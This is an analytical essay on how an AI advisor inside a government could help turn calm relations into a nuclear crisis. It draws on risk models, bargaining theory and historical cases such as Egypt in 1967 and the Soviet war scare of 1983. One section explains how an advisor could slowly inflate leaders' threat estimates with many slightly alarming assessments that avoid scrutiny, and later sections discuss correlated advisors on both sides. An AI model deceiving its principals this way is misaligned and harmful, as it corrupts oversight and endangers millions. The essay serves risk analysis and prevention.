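On the mean figures in Danger Calm, calm periods contribute about half of the risk. In the model, a US–Russian crisis begins in roughly 2.7 per cent of years and lasts between 13 and 30 days, so the two countries are in crisis only about 0.16 per cent of the time. If the other half of the risk falls within that time, a day of crisis is roughly 600 times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

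Barrett and colleagues assumed the difference between the two versions, so this is not evidence that calm periods are dangerous. They also had no data on how leaders behave. They give a leader who receives a serious false warning, on average, a one-third chance of launching in calm periods and a one-half chance in a crisis. The first number is based on a single case, the Norwegian rocket, and the second on none. Their false alarm rates date from 1977 to 1983, and they think their estimate of how often crises occur is probably too high. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges than to any particular value.

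Crises are so dangerous in the model mainly because the standard of proof is lower. In low tension, each country waits until satellites and radars both show an attack. In a crisis, a single warning that nobody has explained in time may be enough. If staff take *y* minutes on average to explain a false alarm, the chance that it is still unexplained after *w* minutes is e^(−w/y). If *y* is 3.5 minutes, a typical value, only 0.3 per cent of false alarms would remain unexplained after 20 minutes, roughly the time available for a missile launched from Russia. After three minutes, the time available for a missile from a nearby submarine, 42 per cent would remain unexplained.

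The same data give a rough estimate of a real likelihood ratio. The United States held six threat assessment conferences over false alarms in those seven years, or one every 426 days. If a real attack were certain to cause a conference, and false alarms caused them equally often in calm and crisis, a conference would be about 426 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one. On that evidence alone, the calm leader from the earlier example would put the chance of an attack at 0.4 per cent, and the leader in a crisis would put it at 81 per cent.

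### Raising the prior slowly

The main objection to relying on calm is that an advisor can raise a leader's prior estimate of an attack without proving that one is imminent. Raising that estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000. A single report that strong would be sensational, and officials would check it. But an advisor could instead produce many assessments with a ratio of only 1.1, each describing something 10 per cent more likely if the other state is preparing to attack than if it is not. Each might be a slightly more pessimistic reading of a speech, a budget or an exercise. Because the ratios multiply, 73 such assessments would be enough.

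A leader who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of imminent attack might not yet be in a crisis. An ordinary false alarm could then start one, as the threat assessment example shows, so the advisor would not have to fabricate an alarm.

NORAD's Cold War procedures had a similar weakness. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to Barrett and colleagues' article, drawing on the nuclear security expert Bruce Blair, reports that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. Strategic intelligence is the general judgement of how likely an attack is, which an AI advisor might help to write. If that judgement were already alarming, one faulty sensor could have been enough to justify high confidence. Whether NORAD still works this way is not public.

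Barrett and colleagues treat the frequency of crises as a fixed input to their model, although they say that third parties can raise tensions in various ways. In Safe Calm, the total risk is roughly proportional to how often crises happen. Even if a sceptic is right that leaders never act on false alarms in calm times, an advisor that doubled the number of crises would still roughly double the risk of a mistaken launch.

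The slow route is harder than the multiplication suggests. Careful officials would not count 73 versions of one suspicion as 73 independent pieces of evidence, although correlated errors are easy to miss. If they knew that an advisor would sound gloomy whatever the other state did, they should give its gloomy reports a likelihood ratio of 1, which would leave their estimate unchanged. The slow route works only while officials believe the advisor would write more reassuring reports if the news were reassuring.

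Honest evidence also makes a leader harder to alarm. Every quiet week and routine visit should make a threat seem a little less likely, and there is a great deal of such evidence between friendly states. Between rivals the evidence is more mixed, and intelligence services are already searching it for threats. According to Chatham House, inflated reports increased the demand for further reports during the Soviet war scare of 1981 to 1983.

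An official who thought an advisor's ratios were slightly too alarming would also have difficulty proving it. Nobody has a record of the weeks before a nuclear attack by a major power, so the probability of any given sign appearing before one is largely guesswork. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, makes a related point about honest systems, which may misread the signals in a nuclear crisis because they have so little data on such crises to learn from.

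Calm protects much better against a single shock than against a slow accumulation of assessments. Suppose the prior between two friendly states is 1 in 10 million, a hundred times lower than in the earlier example. A single dramatic report would have to be a hundred times stronger to have the same effect. The slow method would need 121 assessments instead of 73, if nothing else changed the leader's mind in the meantime.

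## What steps lead from calm relations to a nuclear crisis?

Suppose the advisor's long run of slightly alarming assessments has led one state's leaders to suspect another of preparing for war. The two states are still at peace, and nothing visible has changed. A nuclear crisis will follow only if the leaders act on their suspicion, the other state notices and reacts, and an event convinces leaders on at least one side that time is short. These steps depend on different people, many of whom never see the advisor's work.

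### Seven conditions

| Condition | Who must believe or agree | Who could refuse | What would end the process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials trust the advisor on the other state's intentions | Analysts and the officials who brief leaders | Agencies that write their own assessments | A serious error on this subject that officials notice |
| Leaders' view of the other state worsens | The head of government and a few close colleagues | Intelligence chiefs, ambassadors and allies who disagree | Continued peaceful behaviour by the other state |
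| Leaders act, through deployments, alerts or ultimatums | Leaders, defence officials and commanders | Commanders, legislators and allies that host forces | A decision to ask the other state privately first |
| The other state sees these acts and responds in kind | The second state's leaders | Their own advisors, who know that they planned no attack | A request for an explanation, or a decision to wait |
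| A trigger occurs | Perhaps nobody | A pilot, captain or duty officer | Both sides stand down before anything happens |
| Neither side backs down | Both leaders | Either leader | A compromise, or one side's retreat |
| Nuclear forces become involved | Leaders, or nobody if existing alert plans already provide for it | Officers in the chain of command | An understanding that keeps nuclear forces at normal readiness |

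The trigger starts the crisis, and the last two conditions determine whether it lasts and how close it comes to nuclear weapons. Without the fourth condition, reports alone could still lead a government into a one-sided crisis, but that crisis could end as soon as somebody disproved the reports.

Officials who trust an advisor to summarise documents have no particular reason to trust it about another government's plans. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that experts at RAND's 2017 workshops disagreed about whether AI should advise leaders on nuclear matters in a crisis at all. Some wanted humans to keep strict control of the task, and others thought that was unrealistic. The paper adds that an advisor with a proven record could make miscalculation less likely. But that record would also make officials take a false warning from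 it more seriously.

Many attempts would probably fail after a leader came to fear an attack but before forces moved. The leader could order more reconnaissance or consult allies, and the other state might never know. Moving forces requires the cooperation of many more people. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Hellman describes how, during the Kosovo conflict in 1999, a British three-star general refused an order from an American four-star general because he thought it might lead to combat with Russian troops at Pristina airport. "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you," he said. He could see the danger, but officers ordered to reinforce a base or bring forward an exercise would have much less reason to object.

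The trigger may require no persuasion. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off to protect it. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, so a single pilot could have used a nuclear weapon without an order from Kennedy. The two groups never met. In a calm month, the stray flight would probably have led only to an exchange of diplomatic notes.

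That day American destroyer crews also used practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one of the submarine's crew, the captain thought war might already have started and ordered his men to arm the torpedo, but another officer talked him out of it.

Public warnings made before a crisis can make it harder for leaders to back down once it starts. On 4 September 1962, Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and a week later Moscow warned that an attack on Cuba would unleash war. After learning of the missiles, Kennedy regretted his warning, saying, "Last month I should have said we don't care." He could still break a commitment, however, and held back when a missile site shot down a U-2, even though he and his advisors had agreed to attack any site that did so.

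### When the false belief stops mattering

An advisor has the most influence over the first three conditions. Once its government has moved forces or issued an ultimatum, the second state has a real reason to worry. If that state responds with forces of its own, the first state has a real reason to worry too. The usual example is May 1967, when Egypt moved forces into Sinai after a false Soviet report about Israeli troops.

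The turning point comes when the other state starts putting its forces on alert. Before then, a government's satellites, embassies and allies are likely to contradict the false report, because the preparations it describes do not exist. Afterwards, these independent sources, which had been the best protection against the false report, correctly show that the other state's forces are going on alert, which confirms the danger.

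The underlying problem is what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself can make another less secure, and neither can be sure of the other's motives. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, applies the idea to peacetime mistrust as well as to crises. He defines inadvertent escalation as one side taking a step it considers harmless but that crosses a line the other considers important. He also warns that when a threatened state responds, the state that provoked it may see the response as unprovoked hostility.

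Likelihood ratios show how large that mistake can be. Suppose the second state would have a 90 per cent chance of going on alert if it were planning an attack, and an 80 per cent chance if the first state's deployments had merely frightened it. The ratio is then about 1.1, so the alert is almost no evidence that it is planning an attack. But leaders who regard their own deployments as obviously defensive may think that a peaceful neighbour would have had only a 5 per cent chance of going on alert, which would give a ratio of 18.

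Intelligent people make this mistake. On 16 October 1962, Kennedy compared the Soviet missiles in Cuba to the United States suddenly putting missiles in Turkey, which he said would be dangerous. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reminded him that the United States had done so. According to Hellman, Kennedy and his colleagues then found reasons to treat the two deployments as fundamentally different.

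Even officials who avoid the mistake face a worse situation than before. A frightened state with forces on alert is more likely to fire on a stray aircraft or read an accident as an attack. The advisor's original report that the other state was dangerous was false at the time, but it has since become partly true.

### Why correcting the error may not be enough

Even if the confrontation began with a falsehood, exposing the falsehood might not help end it. Fearon's influential article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) suggests why. He asks why rational leaders ever fight, given that both sides would be better off agreeing to the same outcome without a war.

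Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *c*A and *c*B as shares of what is in dispute, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Because war always costs something, the range exists whenever the states are rational, dislike gambling on war and can divide what they are arguing about.

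The difficulty is to explain why leaders might fail to reach a settlement in that range. Fearon finds two convincing reasons.

Leaders know more than anyone else about their own forces and their willingness to fight, and they may gain by exaggerating or hiding either. In Fearon's model, a statement that carries no risk or expense for the government making it generally doesn't change the other state's demands or the risk of war, because a government would say whatever helped it most. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders had expected bluster from St Petersburg and gave the warning little weight.

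A state falsely accused of preparing an attack would face the same problem in reverse. It would truthfully deny the accusation, but a state planning a surprise attack would also deny it, so the denial would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Fearon mainly analyses states that want to look tougher than they are, but he notes that states may also hide their willingness to fight to protect a first strike or avoid looking like the aggressor. Pulling troops back would be more convincing because it requires a sacrifice, but it would also leave the state exposed if its rival did intend to attack.

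The first government might instead discover its advisor's error itself. It would no longer need to take its rival's word about the original report. But it would have to persuade the rival that its own deployments resulted from faulty advice, which a government caught preparing for war might also claim.

Fearon's other reason is that states may be unable to commit themselves to a settlement, even if neither is hiding anything. He compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each like best to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. For states, the problem arises when attacking first greatly improves the chance of winning. If A wins with probability *p*f when it attacks first and *p*s when B does, a stable peace requires:

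*p*f − *p*s < *c*A + *c*B

Suppose that war would cost each side 20 per cent, for a combined cost of 40 per cent, and that A would normally win 60 per cent of the time if it struck first and 40 per cent if it struck second. The difference is 20 percentage points, which is less than the combined cost, so peace is stable. If both sides then move forces to exposed forward positions, those chances might become 75 and 30 per cent. The difference is now 45 points, so whatever settlement they reached, at least one side would gain by attacking. The forces would still be in those positions even if both sides found out that the crisis began with a false report.

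But under the same formula, no advantage from striking first could outweigh the harm of a nuclear war if both states could retaliate. The left-hand side is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, while the harm to each state would far exceed the value of whatever they were disputing. Fearon also doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks they narrow the range of possible settlements, which makes other problems harder to solve.

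The formula does not cover a leader who believes that the other side is about to attack anyway. Fearon regards that as a coordination problem that two governments should be able to solve by talking. This is plausible as long as each still believes what the other says, but less so if one has spent months reading that the other is lying.

A settlement can also fail because it would shift the future balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a bloody war. States trying to de-escalate a crisis could face a milder version of this problem if the side that withdrew first lost a position it might need.

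Rivals may also have a commitment problem before any AI misleads them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that competition to build superhuman AI creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because states cannot commit to a settlement beforehand. If so, the United States and China would still have serious reasons to distrust each other after a false report was withdrawn.

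Britain and France would have far fewer. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what each state could gain by winning, so when two states have almost nothing to fight over, even a small war has very high relative costs and almost any settlement is better. His theory therefore gives a reason, separate from the psychology of alarm, to expect a correction to work much better between friendly states than between rivals. It explains how a crisis could outlast the error that caused it, but it does not imply that the crisis would usually end in war.

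### The arithmetic of a chain

If officials already trust the advisor, six conditions remain. The chance that all six hold is the product of each condition's chance given that all the earlier ones hold. The values below are illustrative.

| Chance of each step | All six steps | At least one success in ten independent attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 65% | 7.5% | 54% |
| 80% | 26% | 95% |

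A sceptic and a pessimist who differ slightly on the probability of each step will differ greatly on the probability of the whole sequence. The historical record can't settle the disagreement, because a handful of cases is too few to distinguish a 50 per cent chance from a 65 per cent chance.

Uncertainty about the inputs also raises the overall chance of a crisis if it affects all the steps together. Suppose a pair of governments is equally likely to be cautious or jumpy, and each step has a 20 per cent chance of happening if they are cautious and an 80 per cent chance if they are jumpy. The average for each step is 50 per cent, but the chance of completing all six is about 13 per cent. That is eight times the result of multiplying the averages, because nearly all of the chance comes from the jumpy case.

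Describing an event in more detail can also easily make it look unlikely. If someone splits one 50 per cent step into three and gives each of those 50 per cent, the total probability falls by a factor of four even though they have learned nothing new. Hellman has moved towards fewer steps in his own work because each extra estimate adds another chance for error and unconscious bias.

### Hellman's chain

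Hellman's model of how nuclear deterrence might fail offers a partial check on these numbers. As Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains, he considered only crises involving Cuba and divided the path to nuclear war into four steps:

- **An event that could start a crisis.** He counted three between 1960 and 2010, or 6 per cent a year. They were the American missiles in Turkey, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defence in eastern Europe.
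- **A major crisis follows.** One of the three events led to one, so he used a chance of one in three. This gives a crisis in about 2 per cent of years.
- **Somebody uses a nuclear weapon.** He put this at 10 to 50 per cent, based on what participants in the 1962 crisis said about the odds. Kennedy thought the chance of war was between one in three and even, while Bundy put it at about 1 per cent.
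- **Full-scale nuclear war follows.** Including this step, Hellman's 2008 estimate for the whole chain was between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year.

Hellman's three starting events were all government actions or threats, so his chain begins at the third of the seven conditions. His one-in-three chance covers the four steps from there to a major nuclear crisis. At 50 per cent each, those four steps would have a combined chance of about 6 per cent. To reach one in three, each would need a chance of about 76 per cent. If his figure is right and the two earlier steps stay at 50 per cent each, the whole chain has a chance of about 8 per cent, roughly five times the result with every step at 50 per cent.

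That figure is probably too high for an ordinary deployment. It rests on three events from one rivalry, which Hellman chose because they looked dangerous. A fuller count would include the many times states have moved forces and made threats without causing a crisis. Scouras is right in *Reflections* that no single method of estimating nuclear risk is a "silver bullet". Still, Hellman's cases suggest that once a government has done something provocative enough, the remaining steps may be much more likely than not to follow.

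The yearly risk is proportional to how often the chain starts, much as in Barrett and colleagues' model, so bad advice that led to one more starting event every 17 years would double that risk.

### Other routes and repeated attempts

A list of steps describes a single route to a crisis, and there may be others. Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that did not involve Cuba. Engineers deal with this by combining the chances of all the sequences that could lead to the same accident. Five separate routes, each with a 1.6 per cent chance, would give a total of about 7.6 per cent. Some routes would also be shorter. For example, a real collision at sea could provide a trigger before anybody had changed their mind about the other state, and an advisor would then only need to make the collision look deliberate.

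A failure that goes only part of the way to disaster can also be a warning. Hellman gives the example of Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. Before then, its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank, completing half of the sequence that eventually destroyed one of the planes.

However, governments can detect failed attempts, and the attempts are not independent. Suppose each failed attempt has a one in five chance of exposing the advisor and ending its use. The chance of success within ten attempts then falls from 15 per cent to about 7. Repetition also helps less when the same people make the decisions, because a cautious government that has rejected one false warning will probably reject the next. In the example of cautious and jumpy governments, at least one of ten tries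 would succeed about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if each try involved a different pair of governments.

This reply assumes that officials will recognise a failed attempt. If a predicted attack never comes, they may decide that the advisor was wrong, or that the other state changed its plans because it saw them preparing. In the second case, they would be more suspicious of the other state and trust the advisor no less. The effect of false warnings therefore depends more on how officials explain them than on how many they receive.

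### One advisor or two

An outside third party can try to mislead both states, as in the Cold War idea of catalytic war, but neither state has any reason to trust it. It has to meet the first condition as well as the other six, and if each has a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 0.8 per cent. An advisor inside one government already has that trust, so it starts with the first condition met. If it raised the chance that leaders became alarmed and the chance that they acted from 50 to 80 per cent each, and the other four conditions stayed at 50 per cent, the overall chance would be 4 per cent.

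The advisor's weakness is that it influences only one side. The second state's leaders know they were not planning an attack, and their own advisors may correctly conclude that the first state is frightened. The leaders might offer an explanation or invite observers. The first state's advisor could still affect how its own government interpreted the offer, but could not prevent it.

Similar advisors serving both governments would remove part of that protection. If both tended to read military activity as hostile, each would treat the other side's precautions as preparation for war. Correlated errors would be enough to cause this, even if the advisors never communicated or shared a plan. If the second advisor also raised the chance that its government responded in kind, and the chance that neither side backed down, to 80 per cent each, the total would rise from 4 per cent to about 10 per cent.

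Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describes a fictional "flash war" set in 2030. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. Chinese AI systems interpret the collision as deliberate and recommend countermeasures, which Taiwan's systems interpret as aggression. Each side's response alarms the other, and the conflict escalates to a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours. The story shows how two systems could reinforce each other's mistakes, but it begins when tension over Taiwan is already extremely high. Some of its systems also deploy weapons automatically, which an advisor cannot do.

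The two-sided case also needs a reason for the advisors to make the same mistake. Rival great powers are unlikely to buy advice on each other from the same company, although models from different companies might learn similar habits from similar data. A more plausible case is two smaller nuclear states that rely on the same foreign supplier. Similar advisors could just as well share a habit of restraint. If each advisor accurately told its government how that government's actions looked to the other side, the fourth condition would be less likely to hold, and the false belief would be less likely to turn into a real threat.

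## Have false or slanted reports ever created a crisis?

Governments have acted on false reports about other states before, so we can compare the chain of steps with real events. None of the four cases below involved an AI, although in one a government used a computer model to judge whether an enemy might soon attack.

| Case | Relations beforehand | Who received the false or slanted reports | Who found the error | What followed |
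| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt and Israel, May 1967 | Rivalry, with fighting between Israel and Egypt's ally Syria | Egypt's leaders | Egypt's own chief of staff | War about three weeks later |
| Pakistan and Israel, December 2016 | No diplomatic relations, but no military dispute either | Pakistan's defence minister | Israel's defence ministry | Nothing |
| Qatar and its neighbours, May 2017 | Formal partnership, after a serious rift in 2014 | Governments and the public across the Gulf | Qatar's government | A blockade that lasted more than three years |
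| The Soviet Union and the United States, 1981 to 1983 | Rivalry, getting worse | Soviet intelligence headquarters and leaders | Some of the officers who wrote the reports | Higher readiness in parts of the Soviet forces, but no war |

### Egypt, May 1967

By the spring of 1967 Israel and Syria were regularly exchanging fire, and Syria was backing guerrilla raids into Israel. On 7 April Israeli aircraft struck deeper into Syria than ever before. Egypt's border with Israel was quieter, and a UN force had patrolled it for ten years. But Egypt had signed a defence pact with Syria the previous November, and other Arab governments were criticising its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, for passivity. On 12 May the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, publicly warned Syria to stop the raids.

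The next day, the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was about to attack Syria. Elbahtimy, in *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, draws on Egyptian records and his interviews with the defence minister of the time. He writes that Soviet officials described about 11 Israeli brigades, and that the warning reached Cairo in at least three ways. The officials told Egyptian intelligence, the foreign ministry, and Anwar Sadat, the speaker of Egypt's parliament, who was passing through Moscow. This may have looked like confirmation, but all three messages came from the same government.

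The warning was false. *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (Ekedahl and Linden, 1970), a study for the CIA, found that Israel did not reinforce its borders or mobilise its reserves until after Egypt had started its own build-up. That build-up began on 14 May, when Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer ordered troops into the Sinai peninsula. His order cited "reliable reports" of huge Israeli troop concentrations (*Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai*, 1967, Jewish Virtual Library).

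General Mohamed Fawzi, Egypt's chief of staff, flew to Damascus on 14 May to check what was happening on the border. He wrote in his memoirs that he found no evidence of Israeli troop concentrations, and that Syrian aerial photographs from the previous two days showed nothing unusual. He reported this to Amer, who did not react. Fawzi began to suspect that the supposed Israeli troops were not the main reason for Egypt's deployment.

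The deployment continued, and Fawzi helped carry it out. On 16 May he wrote to ask the commander of the UN force to withdraw his observers from the border. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Fawzi explained that Egyptian troops were in Sinai to be ready if Israel attacked any Arab country. That reason applied whether or not Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border.

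On 22 May Nasser announced he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel had long said it would treat a closure as an act of war. In a speech that day Nasser described the Soviet warning as "accurate information". On 29 May, two weeks after Fawzi's visit, the Egyptian and Soviet ambassadors repeated the claim to the UN Security Council. Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June. By then the original report hardly mattered, because both countries had mobilised and the straits were closed.

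The Soviets had made similar claims twice before without causing a war. In October 1966, Soviet officials accused Israel of massing troops to invade Syria, but a UN investigation did not support the accusation. In February 1967, a Soviet newspaper published another such claim. Ekedahl and Linden suggest that the first false report encouraged Egypt and Syria to sign their defence pact three weeks later. If so, it made Egypt more likely to act on the third report, even though it didn't cause a crisis itself. The air strikes in April, Eshkol's warning and the criticism of Nasser had also raised the pressure on Egypt by May.

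Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union spread the story. Ginor (2003), in *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967*, argues that it was disinformation meant to get Egypt to provoke an Israeli strike, so that Soviet forces could intervene against Israel. If she is right, the Soviet Union used a false report to set off a catalytic war.

Elbahtimy doubts this because Soviet leaders were cautious once the crisis had begun. In late May, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told an Egyptian delegation in Moscow that Egypt had already won politically and militarily, and asked, "What do you want now?" A Soviet diplomat privately pleaded with the Egyptians not to start a war. But officials who were alarmed on 26 May could still have lied on 13 May, perhaps without expecting Nasser to go so far. Ekedahl and Linden think Soviet officials probably did not believe the story, and used it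 to push Egypt into protecting Syria or to frighten Syria into restraint. Soviet officials had also advised both countries to stay calm, but Egypt's leaders ignored that advice even though they accepted the warning.

This was probably not a nuclear crisis. The historian Avner Cohen concluded that Israel hurriedly assembled a few crude nuclear devices just before the war, but both sides were preparing to fight with conventional weapons. A confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union was the larger nuclear risk, but Soviet generals made clear to the Egyptian visitors that they did not want one.

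### Two fake statements, in 2016 and 2017

In December 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. The article attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had stopped being Israel's defence minister seven months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, apparently did not notice the error. As the Modern War Institute recounts, he replied on Twitter that Israel should remember Pakistan was a nuclear-armed state too. Israel's defence ministry answered that the story was fictitious. Neither country is known to have moved any forces.

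This was a bad mistake for a senior official of a nuclear-armed state to make, but he did little because of it. Posting a message takes almost no effort, so a person may do it on much weaker evidence than they would need to raise an alert. Pakistan and Israel are also thousands of kilometres apart, and neither was planning a war with the other. Even if Asif had gone on believing the story, Pakistan had no obvious next step.

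Five months later, a similar falsehood had much larger consequences. Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, hackers posted fake remarks attributed to Qatar's emir on the website of the country's state news agency. The remarks praised Iran and Hamas and suggested that Donald Trump might not last long as president. Within hours, Qatar's government said the agency had been hacked, but Saudi and Emirati media went on reporting the remarks as real. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and closed their borders, ports or airspace to it. The blockade ended in January 2021.

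The quarrel began years before the hack. In 2014 Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain withdrew their ambassadors from Qatar for about eight months, accusing it of interfering in their affairs and supporting the Muslim Brotherhood. In June 2017 they and Egypt issued demands over the same long-standing complaints, including those about Qatar's links with Islamist groups and its television network, Al Jazeera. Withdrawing the invented remarks did not settle these complaints.

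Some of the governments that reacted may not have been deceived. In July 2017 American intelligence officials told *The Washington Post* that the United Arab Emirates had arranged the hack, which it denied. If the officials were right, the false statements were mainly a pretext, and at least one blockading government knew that. None of the five states had nuclear weapons.

In both cases the fake was a public statement, and the country it was attributed to denied it almost at once. The denial ended the matter between Pakistan and Israel but not between Qatar and its neighbours, so speed of detection can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that Qatar's neighbours already had reasons to punish it and an easy way to do so, although two cases can't prove this.

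### How the Soviet Union collected signs of an attack

In the early 1980s, the Soviet government misled itself about the threat of a surprise nuclear attack. Its leaders feared one and asked their intelligence services to look for signs of it, and the services reported some.

Soviet relations with the United States were poor and getting worse. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Ronald Reagan was expanding American forces, and NATO planned to put new American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983. Many senior Soviet officers had also lived through the German surprise attack of 1941. Yuri Andropov headed the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence agency. In March 1981 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the agency's main task was to detect an attack in time.

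The project was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) lists some of the signs intelligence officers were to look for: unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, big blood drives, museums moving their collections and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. Each could happen before a nuclear war, but most also happen for ordinary reasons.

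Anyone watching for a long list of such signs will nearly always find something to report. The Soviet bloc's intelligence services did not settle on their list of 292 indicators until 1986. To illustrate, if each indicator had a 2 per cent chance of appearing by coincidence in any fortnight, independently of the others, about six would appear in an average fortnight. A fortnight with none would occur about once in 14 years.

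Moscow made this worse in February 1983, when the KGB told its London station and others in NATO countries to report every two weeks, whether or not they had learned anything new. Much of what is publicly known about RYaN comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015.

The political officers in the London station did not believe an American attack was imminent, but they sent alarming material because headquarters wanted it. Regular reports of finding nothing could, in principle, have reassured Moscow. Two of the officers complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station might be partly to blame. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said stations had to pass on alarming information even if they doubted it.

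Such reports were almost worthless as evidence, and agreement between stations added little because officers at every station were following the same instructions. A reader in Moscow who did not know how the reports were produced could easily have given them more weight than they deserved.

American agencies may have unintentionally added to the problem. The FBI told the advisory board that some American double agents had given the Soviet Union material on military programmes that could suggest the United States was able and willing to strike first. Soviet officials also believed the new Pershing II missile could fly 2,500 kilometres and hit Moscow from West Germany, but its range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach the city.

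### The computer model

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also describes a computer model that the KGB developed in the 1970s and began using in 1979. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data into a single measure of Soviet strength. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, and the Politburo reportedly received results monthly.

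The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and expressed Soviet strength relative to that:

| Soviet score | How the model's designers interpreted it |
| --- | --- |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | Dangerously inferior |

By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen three-quarters of the way from the safe level to the critical one. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and military leaders were to tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The review also contains a claim, whose source is redacted, that the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the score, or that the model was linked to military operations.

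The model measured relative power, and its designers assumed that an American government with a decisive advantage might attack. A weak Soviet economy would therefore look like a growing threat of war. For example, if American power grew by 5 per cent a year and Soviet power by 2 per cent, the score would fall from 45 to below 40 in just over four years, even if the United States did nothing hostile.

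Much of the data may have been accurate. American simulations suggested that Soviet forces were vulnerable and could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required after a surprise attack. The weakest part of the model was its assumption about American intentions, which economic data could not test. The board thought the model's apparent precision might still have appealed to Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers.

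Miles, by contrast, places RYaN in a KGB research institute and argues that it was still a research project in 1983. In October of that year, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, considered it a waste of time. The two accounts may partly describe different things, since the KGB could have had a working calculation of relative strength while it was still designing a system to analyse warning signs.

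### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. That year's exercise included new release procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness through several levels of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

The Soviet Union and its allies watched more closely than usual. According to the advisory board, they flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. On 8 or 9 November, KGB headquarters told its stations in Western Europe to look for signs of an attack.

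The board concluded that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared a first strike, and that at least some forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer one. It wrote that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". But it found the depth of Soviet concern "difficult to gauge" and noted that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) defend the board's view in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*. They call the board's review the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real, and they point out that its writers had access to all the American intelligence files. The project they run at the National Security Archive spent 12 years trying to get the review released.

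Miles objects that American files cannot show what Soviet leaders believed. He examined records from former Soviet allies and interviews with Soviet officials. East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand and told their leaders that it did not reflect NATO's real assessment. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Soviet military was also listening to NATO's nuclear communications and thought it would recognise a real order to launch.

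The Politburo held an emergency meeting in September about the downed Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise never came to his attention. Miles adds that the Soviet General Staff immediately accepted that Stanislav Petrov's missile alarm in September was false, which would be odd if commanders had been expecting an attack.

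He also argues that most accounts of a near-war depend on Gordievsky, even when they cite each other. Books that repeat Gordievsky's story are therefore not independent evidence for it. Gordievsky described a telegram from Moscow reporting an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives.

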